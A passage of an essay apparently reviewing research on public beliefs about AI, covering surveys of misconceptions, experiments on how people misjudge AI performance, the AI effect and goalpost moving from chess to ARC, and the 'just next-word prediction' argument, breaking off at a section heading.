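In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 adults what an AI system does when someone asks it a question. The education scholar Punya Mishra reanalysed the answers in *How do people think AI works* (2026) and reported that 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the answer the pollsters counted as correct, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next.

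Mishra worries that people who think chatbots draw on a database will trust them too much, because they assume the facts have been checked. That seems right for factual questions, but for anything new, the same belief should make people trust chatbots too little. A database can't contain a proof that nobody has written, so someone who believes this has an honest reason to think the Navier–Stokes story must be false, or that the proof was already in the database. They could think this without feeling threatened. The belief may also explain another of the Wisconsin results, that 42% agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do.

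Using AI doesn't seem to correct people's misconceptions about it. Among regular users in the Searchlight data, 44% chose the database answer and 27% chose the correct one, nearly the same as everyone else. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a larger survey from July 2026, in which 5,154 adults judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works.

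Some of this ignorance is only about vocabulary. YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew that "LLM" stands for large language model, the type of system behind most chatbots. Most people seem to know that AI can make things up, even if many don't know the word "hallucinate". Mishra reported that only 51% knew what the word means when applied to AI, and concluded that half the public doesn't know about the problem, but two months later 74% of Eom and colleagues' respondents agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer.

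People wouldn't be able to tell what AI can do just from knowing how it works. Someone who has learned that AI "guesses the next word" can't work out from that description whether it can write a legal contract or a proof.

People also disagree about which products are AI. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) reports a poll of 1,527 American adults from November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Of these adults, 61% counted chatbots as AI, 38% counted translation tools, and only 31% counted navigation apps that plan a route. Gustafson and colleagues took this as an illustration of the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once machines do it. A single poll can't show this effect because it can't show that anyone changed their mind. Many people may never have thought of a navigation app as AI, since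 companies sold it to them as a map. Most people who say a navigation app isn't AI will still follow its directions, so their answer doesn't mean they doubt that it works.

### Estimates set against measured scores

None of these polls checks people's beliefs against a test result. A few experiments do, and the errors they found run in both directions.

The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version that is now very old, got 82% of them right, while people got 67%. The problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. As Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe, they then paid participants to predict the performance of either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person, in three steps:

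1. Participants saw a problem and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, would solve it.
2. They learned whether it had solved a different problem, which might be easy or hard for humans.
3. They revised their estimate for the first problem.

Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for AI. In their study, participants lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by about three points for every ten-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, when they should hardly have lowered it. They also lost more confidence after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

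Projection can lead someone to greatly underestimate an AI system after seeing it make a single mistake. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be good or poor at mathematics, then sees it fail a very easy problem. A person who is good at mathematics might fail such a problem 5% of the time, and a person who is poor at it 50% of the time. If the observer applies these rates to the system, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is good from 50% to 9%. But a good AI system whose errors are unrelated to human difficulty might fail 18% of easy problems, the rate at which ChatGPT failed all the problems in the study. If a poor system still fails half, the probability should be 26%. (Apart from the 18%, these figures are invented.) The observer's estimate is too low because they applied a rule that works well for people, and they would make the same error even with no stake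 in the result.

Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gives parents advice. They showed parents real answers from the chatbot that were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is no help, but it is a more human mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the stranger answers put some parents off a good system. Internet clips of chatbots failing trivial questions could well have the same effect on a much larger audience.

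*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether an AI's mistakes on easy tasks reduce people's use of it more than mistakes on hard tasks. The 577 participants saw a system that draws diagrams make errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. More errors led to less use, but errors on the easier tasks did not reduce use significantly more. The study measured willingness to use the tool, which can stay the same even when a person's opinion of it falls, so the result limits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding without overturning it.

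Projection can also make people overrate AI. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, AI did better than people on hard problems and worse on easy ones, so it was best to use it only for the hard ones. When the researchers gave the AI a humanlike presentation, with a name and text that appeared as if being typed, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when they presented it as a black box. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people overestimate AI's performance relative to their own, and expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others even after seeing evidence that it isn't.

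Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. According to UC Irvine (2025), people judged accuracy better when the wording of the explanations conveyed the model's uncertainty.

Users also misjudge what AI does for them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks and underestimate how often they will turn to it. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Heavy users may therefore be wrong when they rate AI more highly than non-users do.

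### Who has used which AI

In YouGov's July 2026 poll, people who said they used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to say it was better than humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creative questions. The public as a whole favoured AI on factual questions (44% said it was better, 18% worse), was split on complex reasoning (33% to 28%) and favoured humans on creative questions (37% to 25%).

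Many people have little or no experience with AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and that roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily. In YouGov's April poll, 31% said they never use AI tools. These non-users could account for everyone who said in a July poll that AI thinks worse than the average person, but the two polls had different respondents, so how much the groups overlap is unknown.

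People who have tried AI have mostly tried the weaker versions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, and that the company's head of ChatGPT expects subscribers to always be a minority of users. According to CBS News, most households that pay for AI spend about $20 a month, and far fewer buy the more expensive plans.

Even someone who tries a product today may be testing an old model. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model whose knowledge ended in April 2024, although people naturally expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one (Willison, 2026). He was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had described a growing gap in people's understanding of AI based on which products they use and what they use them for. The use matters because AI has improved fastest at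 work that a computer can check, such as software. In YouGov's April poll, 60% had used AI to look up the answer to a question, but only 11% had used it to help with coding, so most users have never seen it do the work it is best at.

It would help to compare what people on free and paid plans believe AI can do. Epoch AI has compared how they use it, in a March 2026 survey with the polling company Ipsos. The 2,021 adults surveyed came from a panel recruited by postal address, which reduces the bias from people volunteering (Epoch AI, 2026). *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that people whose employer paid for their subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans, with those who paid for themselves in between. This fits the idea that better tools lead to higher estimates of what AI can do, but employers may simply buy subscriptions for the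 staff whose work suits AI.

The link between use and belief has the same weakness, because using AI may convince people that it is capable, or people who already think so may use it more. Republicans, for instance, rated AI above most of the public figures in YouGov's July poll more often than Democrats did, but they also used AI more and expected better effects on society, so the poll can't show which came first.

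A researcher could test how much of the gap between non-users' and heavy users' estimates comes from inexperience by giving a random half of a group of non-users one of the best current models for a month, to use on tasks from their own work with results they can check. If their estimates rose to match those of heavy users with similar jobs, inexperience would explain most of the gap. Anyone who watched the model succeed at a task for a month and still denied that it could do it would be a much better candidate for motivated denial than the 29% in YouGov's poll.

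## Changing the standard after a machine succeeds

In *Machines Who Think*, her history of artificial intelligence, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever an early programmer got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics would join in objecting that the computer wasn't really thinking. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) uses her remark to introduce this pattern, known as the AI effect. The best-known statement of the effect is in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the theorem that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later explained that he had been talking about intelligence itself, which he thought many people define as whatever machines can't do yet.

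A person can change their standard after a machine succeeds without denying what the machine can do. Someone who says that chess never took intelligence usually accepts that the computer won. The change becomes denial when it lets the person stop believing that the machine can do the task. For example, a translator might decide that a clean page of machine output is "not really translation" and then tell a client that machines can't translate. This misleads a client who only wanted to know whether a Spanish reader would understand the machine-translated contract.

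McCorduck's remark also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The people who had called checkers a test of intelligence may not have been the critics who dismissed it after a machine played it well. Moving the goalposts means replacing a test of intelligence with a harder or different one after a machine has passed it. To show that someone did this, we need to know what that person said both before and after the machine passed.

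### Chess, Go and the Turing test

Hofstadter himself is a good example. The AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979, Hofstadter similarly guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and so might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but concluded that a machine could play well without deep thought, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, won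 a full match in May 1997 without the general intelligence Hofstadter had once guessed it would need.

Attention then moved to Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. Two months after Kasparov lost the match, an article in the same newspaper predicted that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the paper this might take a hundred years. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, arguably the best player in the world, four games to one. According to ISRF (2025), DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described AlphaGo as an intelligent agent that was learning to improve its own thinking, although the company's scientific paper was more restrained. Lee later retired, saying that "there is an entity that cannot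 be defeated."

Other people were less impressed. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then researchers at Stanford University, noticed that people often seemed defensive when they discussed such milestones. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that the talk would drift to what AI couldn't do yet, and that Monin kept hearing that each new success was only mimicry and pattern matching. The standard in the 1997 newspaper article was only a win, but Krašovec argues that critics of AI have since belittled AlphaGo's achievement because the program has no sentience.

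In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test by convincing a third of the judges that it was human. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in *The New Yorker*, thought the result mostly showed how easy the test was to game. He proposed a harder one, in which a machine would watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it.

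A much more convincing pass came in 2025, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators talk for five minutes to a person and a language model at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like a young introvert who knew internet slang, interrogators chose it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions the figure was 36%, which still fulfils Turing's prediction. Jones and Bergen described the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is, and only indirectly of how intelligent it is.

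### Identity threat

Pride in being human is one possible reason for these changes. Identity threat is the sense that a fact endangers something that makes oneself, one's profession or humankind special. Most psychologists who study identity threat from AI start from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. They argued that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. A group that does badly in one comparison can look for another. In an experiment by the French psychologist Gérard Lemaine, groups of children competed to build the best hut. The group with worse materials started building things around its hut, which gave it another way to win.

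Tajfel and Turner called this social creativity. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, think it is the most practical response to AI, because competing harder is unlikely to work against machines that keep improving. Someone outdone by a machine could put more value on a trait the machine lacks, or less on the trait where it won. Neither requires a false belief about the machine. The children with the worse hut didn't have to pretend it was better, and a person who decides that kindness matters more than Go can still admit that AlphaGo plays better. Social creativity might even make denial less common by removing the need for it.

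*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea using the defeat of a human Go champion. A preliminary study found that the defeat threatened people's sense that rationality and refinement distinguish humans. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more inclined to see traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as something humans do better. In a fourth, people who felt that humans had lost their distinctiveness in the threatened traits also placed more value on the other traits.

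Krašovec has a different explanation, which doesn't depend on pride. Humans experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other. When a machine behaves intelligently, they feel pressure to conclude that it is self-aware. They are sure it isn't, so they decide that it isn't intelligent either. Krašovec contrasts this with the ELIZA effect, which stays playful because users know that a simple program has no mind. If Krašovec is right, someone with no stake in human superiority would still deny that AlphaGo is intelligent, and separating intelligence from consciousness would do more to change their view than reassurance about human worth. The argument is philosophical, and Krašovec doesn't test it.

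### Santoro and Monin's experiments

Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants to test whether news about AI changes people's idea of what it means to be human. They started from a list of 20 attributes.

| Shared with AI | Distinctively human |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
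| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the division into shared and distinctive attributes, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each one. As expected, the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. But respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, including doing computations and remembering things, which ordinary computers had done better than people for decades. Some respondents may have been thinking of what humans can do with tools. If not, this preliminary survey gives clearer evidence than the later experiments that people underrate machines.

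In the main test, half of about 800 people read "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships. However, they did not give lower ratings to the attributes humans share with AI. This surprised Santoro and Monin, who had predicted a drop. Santoro told Simmons that although humans may no longer be the best at logic, participants still considered it just as central to human nature.

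The later studies tested rival explanations. The article might have led readers to think of a non-human thing as a person, and any such thing might have had the same effect. Or participants might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. The effect persisted in these tests, and in the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it.

Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI Effect", which is confusing because McCorduck had noticed something different. McCorduck's critics stopped counting a task as thinking once a computer could do it. In Santoro and Monin's experiments, ratings of logic and language stayed the same while ratings of other attributes rose. Participants were also rating how essential each attribute is to being human, and someone can think that logic takes great intelligence without thinking it the most human thing about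 us. The experiments therefore show that people's values shifted, but not that anyone denied what AI can do.

The shift may happen even without a threat. Someone who reads an article about motorcycles and is then asked what is essential to a bicycle will probably give more weight to pedals, which motorcycles lack, but will not decide that wheels are unimportant. This is the same pattern that Santoro and Monin found, though the bicycle example involves no threat to anyone's pride.

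A later finding is harder to explain this way. *Unity without uniformity* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies involving generative AI. Reminding participants of the technology led them to stress the mental traits that set humans apart, especially if they strongly believed that humans rank above everything else. That fits Turing's guess about people who believe in human superiority. It isn't obvious why a mere contrast, like the one between bicycles and motorcycles, would affect those people more, although they may have thought harder about the question.

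Santoro and Monin's participants had read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the two researchers wondered whether regular users would stop feeling threatened. Judging by the results of Zhou and colleagues, the effect didn't vanish as soon as people had heard of chatbots.

Contact with AI can also make people less sure that humans are special. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, asked 133 people about their minds before and after showing them ChatGPT answering difficult questions. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to their own ability to think and feel, but rated the human mind as less unique. The higher self-ratings could be a defence of the ego, but people intent on defending humankind would have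 resisted rating the human mind as less unique. Because the same people answered both times, some of the change may have come from answering again.

People also don't simply value whatever AI lacks. Lewis (2025), in *Great Work*, summarises nine studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki, with 2,320 participants. People who felt that automation threatened their careers prioritised creative skills over technical and social ones. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* reports that competition from foreign workers had no such effect, and that Gamez-Djokic was surprised social skills did not benefit as creativity did. Monin had expected employers to want interpersonal skills more as AI spread. The participants seem to have been planning ahead, since they thought creativity was harder to automate and would go well with AI. That is a judgement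 about the job market, and whether it is sound doesn't depend on the person's self-image.

### Whether people downgrade what machines do well

Xu and colleagues found the decline that Santoro and Monin had looked for. They studied agency, meaning the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communication. In three experiments, 920 Chinese participants rated seven such abilities from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans").

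In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. A second group read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example. A control group read nothing. The second experiment used the same two texts without the control group. In the third, everyone first read about recent advances. One group then read that robots' behaviour was enough to show an agency similar to ours, and the other read that the behaviour was not enough, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different.

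| Experiment | Participants | Agency rating, more threatening text | Agency rating, less threatening text | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 350 | 4.85 | 5.27 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 330 | 4.63 | 4.84 | 0.23 |

The control group's rating in the first experiment was 5.01, significantly higher than that of the group that read about ChatGPT but not significantly different from that of the Roomba group. So only the impressive robots changed people's answers much. In the second and third experiments, Xu and colleagues also asked about experience, meaning the capacity to have feelings, desires and a personality. These ratings stayed between 6.1 and 6.2 whichever text people read.

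This is the reverse of Santoro and Monin's pattern, in which ratings rose for the traits that machines lacked and stayed the same for the shared ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies asked about traits that people had long conceded to machines, such as computation and detecting sounds, so there was nothing left to downgrade. They also note that all participants in their second experiment had read about some kind of robot, which might have raised everyone's ratings of experience equally. The scale may be another reason, since a rating already above 6 out of 7 has little room to rise.

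A more serious problem is that the scale puts humans at one end and robots at the other, so a rating falls if a person decides that planning is either less essential for humans or more essential for robots. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT can plan may reasonably choose a rating closer to the robots' end without thinking that planning is any less essential for humans. Even the lowest average, 4.63, was on the human side of the midpoint.

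The evidence that a threat caused the change is weaker than the evidence that the change occurred. In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues measured how much people felt that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and this feeling accounted for about a fifth of the effect (0.08 of 0.42 points). In the third experiment, they tried to change the feeling directly, but the texts they used also gave people different information about what robots are. An honest reader who was told that robots have humanlike agency would answer differently from one who was told the opposite, so the experiment does not meet the condition that a test of motive should change only the threat.

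None of this is denial, because participants believed what they read about the robots, and any change they made to their idea of humanity came afterward. In the first experiment, those who read about impressive robots rated robots' agency at 5.18 out of 7, compared with 3.06 among those who read about the Roomba.

### Competence denial

The most direct evidence for denial comes from *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference poster that summarises ten studies. Zero-sum beliefs, the idea that AI can gain only if humans lose, made people feel that AI threatened human identity. They responded by refusing to identify with AI and by what Wang calls "competence denial". The effect was stronger when AI was superior at the task and when the task was one that humans and AI share, and weaker when the task was dangerous.

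This is roughly what one would expect if people had a motive to deny the AI's competence. Ordinary doubt should shrink when an AI system is clearly superior, but Wang reports that the defensive reaction grew. The finding on danger fits too, because few people's self-respect depends on being good at clearing mines, though participants could also have believed that engineers take more care over machines for dangerous work. Wang's abstract omits the sample sizes, the effect sizes and how the studies measured competence denial. Rating the AI as incompetent after watching it succeed would be motivated denial in the strict sense, but a low guess about how good an AI would be might only be pessimism. Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis, in *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, study a similar belief, that technology gains autonomy at people's expense, but the aversion in their title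 is a dislike of the technology, which people can feel without doubting that it works.

A questionnaire can easily confuse denying an AI's capabilities with making a claim about what goes on inside it. *Dimensions of AI de-anthropomorphization* describes a survey measure of how far users deny AI's humanlike qualities, with nine factors that cover rational thought, emotional depth and social understanding. A person who says that a chatbot has no emotional depth has not denied a capability, and is quite possibly right. A person who says "It can't reason" might be denying something the chatbot has demonstrably done or commenting on its internal process, and would give the same survey answer in either case.

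A researcher could test for goalpost moving more directly by asking participants to read a description of a legal exam and set the score that shows real competence. Some would then learn that an AI system had scored five points above their mark, and others that a law student had. Everyone could then revise their mark. People might have a legitimate reason to raise it for the AI, such as suspecting that it had seen the questions, so the researcher would tell everyone that the exam was new. Half of each group would already have read something that made human distinctiveness feel threatened but contained no news about AI's abilities. If the threat led people to raise the mark for the AI but not for the student, the result would be hard to explain without motivated denial.

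### How many people feel threatened

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on an Elon University poll of 1,505 American adults in May 2026. In the poll, 64% agreed that by replacing people in most tasks, "AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life." The other 36% chose an opposing statement, that AI would free people from routine tasks and let them find greater purpose. Respondents apparently had to pick one, so the 64% probably includes some who didn't feel strongly either way.

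People who agree with that statement aren't underrating AI, because the statement assumes that AI will replace humans in most tasks. Someone who thought the technology was a fraud would have no reason to fear for anyone's sense of purpose. The poll shows that many people who expect a great deal from AI also don't welcome the prospect. Some may be tempted to deny what AI can do, but they weren't doing so when polled.

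Personal feelings of threat were much less common. Among the 1,163 respondents who used large language models, 9% said they felt threatened always or very often when they thought about AI, 7% felt obsolete and 5% felt useless, while 45% felt curious. In the same group, 56% thought AI models were smarter than them, up from 49% in early 2025. Thaler found in experiments that people distort news about themselves and their party but not news that is merely unpleasant, which suggests that the 9% are more likely than the 64% to be in motivated denial. However, users are not typical, because someone who feels humiliated by a chatbot may well stop using it and so be missing from these figures.

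### When a test deserves to be dropped

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess was reasonable, though it can look suspicious. People took chess as a sign of general intelligence because every good player they knew was a person, who could also hold a conversation and find the way home. Deep Blue could do neither. Winning at chess is good evidence of general intelligence only if a machine without it would be unlikely to win. Deep Blue won without it, which showed that chess does not require general intelligence, so it would have been a mistake to keep using chess as the test. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) makes the general point that new tests may "simply reflect an increasing understanding of what intelligence is."

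The best-known argument for choosing tests differently is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet. It defines skill as how well a system does a task, and intelligence as how efficiently the system learns new skills, given its experience and the knowledge it started with. With enough training data, a developer can bring a system to nearly any level of skill, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much practice went into it. If two students both get 90% on an exam, but one studied for a weekend and the other for six years, we don't conclude that they learn equally fast.

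Test questions and answers can also leak into training data, because researchers usually publish their benchmarks online and developers train models on enormous amounts of online text. In 2024 a team at Scale AI checked for this by writing about a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which showed that leakage was real. The leading models did about as well on them as on GSM8K, so leakage could not explain their success.

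Of these two objections, only leakage is a reason to doubt the capability, because a system that has memorised the answers may fail on new questions. Someone can follow Chollet and decline to call a system intelligent, but his distinction gives them no grounds for denying that it can do the task. A hospital choosing software to read scans, for example, can ignore how many millions of images the software needed in training, provided that it reads new scans well.

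Chollet's own test, ARC, consists of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on when it is fair to move the goalposts, traces the scores on ARC's three versions. At the time of the first version, the best models scored around 5%, while people solved nearly everything. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. A second version followed in early 2025, and leading models took about a year to approach human level on it. The third version, from March 2026, puts the solver in interactive environments to explore. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

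A critic could call the release of new versions of ARC goalpost moving. *Summits and Goalposts* defends it with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished between revising a theory in a way that makes new predictions and revising it only to explain away contrary evidence. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers calculated where an unseen planet must be, looked there and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding small circles to the planets' paths to fit what they had already observed. Each version of ARC comes with a testable claim about which abilities current systems lack, whereas a commentator who responds to each success by saying "that isn't real reasoning either" has made no prediction that could fail.

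Some people have always preferred a stricter test. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and applies them to the claim that current systems already qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a humanlike profile of mental abilities or on the efficiency of learning did not, and an economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Two people who use different definitions can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either of them having changed their standard.

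Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the definition influences company valuations and regulation, and that a standard deserves less trust when its author benefits from the result. This also applies to people who loosen standards, since a company that wants to announce AGI has a reason to choose an easy test, just as an illustrator who dreads AGI has a reason to choose an impossible one.

### Three checks on a new standard

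When someone proposes a new standard after a machine has met the old one, three checks help to tell an improvement from an excuse.

1. Did anyone state the new standard before the machine succeeded? If so, its authors can't have designed it to exclude that success.
2. Do people have to pass it too? If most people would fail, then failing it can't show that a machine falls short of human intelligence.
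3. Could any result satisfy it? If not, it isn't a test, and no demonstration bears on it.

ARC does well on all three. Chollet described the second version before its release and predicted that o3 would struggle with it. Ordinary people can solve the puzzles. Chollet also named an end point, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

The Turing test is also a fair standard. Turing published its conditions in 1950, human participants have to convince the interrogator too, and GPT-4.5 met the conditions in 2025. The standards that people have proposed in its place are more interesting.

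A tougher version of the game is one of them. Five minutes with an ordinary interrogator is an easy test, and GPT-4.5 did best when it acted like someone with less to say. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and their rules have each judge interview each candidate for two hours. A doubter and an enthusiast agreed on this standard more than twenty years before GPT-4.5. Human candidates face the same interviews, and a machine could win. Anyone who demands a two-hour test now can fairly cite the bet, even if they have only just heard of it.

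Marcus proposed his video-watching test after one supposed success but long before the convincing one. Most people can watch a comedy and say why a scene is funny, and it is clear whether a program has answered the questions. The test also passes the checks, so Marcus and anyone else who adopted it ought to be impressed by a program that succeeds.

The oldest alternative, and the hardest to defend, comes from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Jefferson did not set this standard to exclude a machine that had already succeeded, since there was none. But Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person, and we don't ask other people for such proof. Jefferson could answer that other people have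 brains like ours, which is a decent reason to assume that they have feelings like ours and to be less sure about a computer. That reason justifies doubt about whether the machine feels anything, but not about whether it can write a good sonnet, which readers can judge from the poem itself.

The first check can be too strict. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a university class that discussed whether a chatbot could be a friend, given that people have real friendships entirely by text. A student with such friendships realised that they had always included an unspoken assumption that the friends would meet if one of them travelled near the other. No one had written this down before chatbots existed, but the student would have felt hurt if a friend had visited a nearby town and not got in touch, so the assumption was already part of those friendships. A standard first stated after a machine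 succeeds is fair if it fits how people judged one another before the machine arrived.

A standard that fails the checks is bad, but people can adopt bad standards through haste or by repeating what they have heard. A stronger sign of motive would be if someone proposed a fair test, watched a machine pass it, and then replaced it with one that nothing could pass. Hofstadter replaced a test after a machine passed it, but in 1979 he had already described the kind of machine that would have impressed him, one that would rather talk about poetry.

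## The argument that AI is just a machine

Someone who can't fault the test a machine has passed can still dismiss the result by saying that the machine only predicts the next word, so it can't really have reasoned. In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named this habit "Justaism", after claims that GPT is "justa next-token predictor" or "justa gigantic autocomplete".

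1. The system is nothing but X, where X is next-word prediction, statistics or code.
2. X cannot do Y, where Y might be reasoning, planning or proving theorems.
3. So the system does not really do Y, whatever it appears to do.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and Y means the same thing throughout, but the meaning of Y often shifts. If Y is producing a correct proof about fluid flow, the conclusion is false, because an AI system has produced such a proof and a computer has checked it. At least one premise must therefore be false. If Y is understanding fluid flow, the proof doesn't settle whether the system understands it, but the argument is then no longer about what the system can do.

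### What next-word prediction involves

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by repeating three steps:

1. It turns all the text so far into numbers and puts them through a long series of calculations. Billions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters, determine the result.
2. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.9.
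3. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again.

Training sets the parameters. The developer's software runs the model on an enormous amount of existing text and, at each token, computes a penalty:

$$-\log p(\text{actual next token}\mid\text{text so far})$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times.

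The formula depends only on the probability, not on how the model arrived at it. A model that looks up a sum gets the same penalty as one that works it out, if both give the answer the same probability. But there are a trillion ways to pair two numbers below a million, so a table of their sums would be impractically large. A method for adding takes up far less room and also works on sums that were not in the training text. Training can therefore favour a method over a table, although it is not guaranteed to find one.

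The claim that next-word prediction can't do a particular task is hard to defend because, as *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out, predicting the next word is a very general description that covers many different tasks. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a logical argument. It may have memorised that famous example, but it can't have memorised every argument of the same form. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes an early model trained only to predict the next character in a set of reviews. It learned to track whether a review was angry or happy because that made its predictions more accurate.

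The description "nothing but next-word prediction" also leaves out the later stages of training. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* demonstrates this with GPT-2, an old model that had only the first stage. Asked who was president in 1880, it continues in the style of a history textbook, with invented facts, instead of answering. Developers now also train models to follow instructions. They reward reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where software can check them. A reasoning model's parameters therefore partly reflect what led to correct answers, not only what a person would have written next. The model still produces one token at a time, but we can't judge its abilities from that, any more than we can judge a novelist's from the fact that she types one letter at a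 time.

### Looking inside

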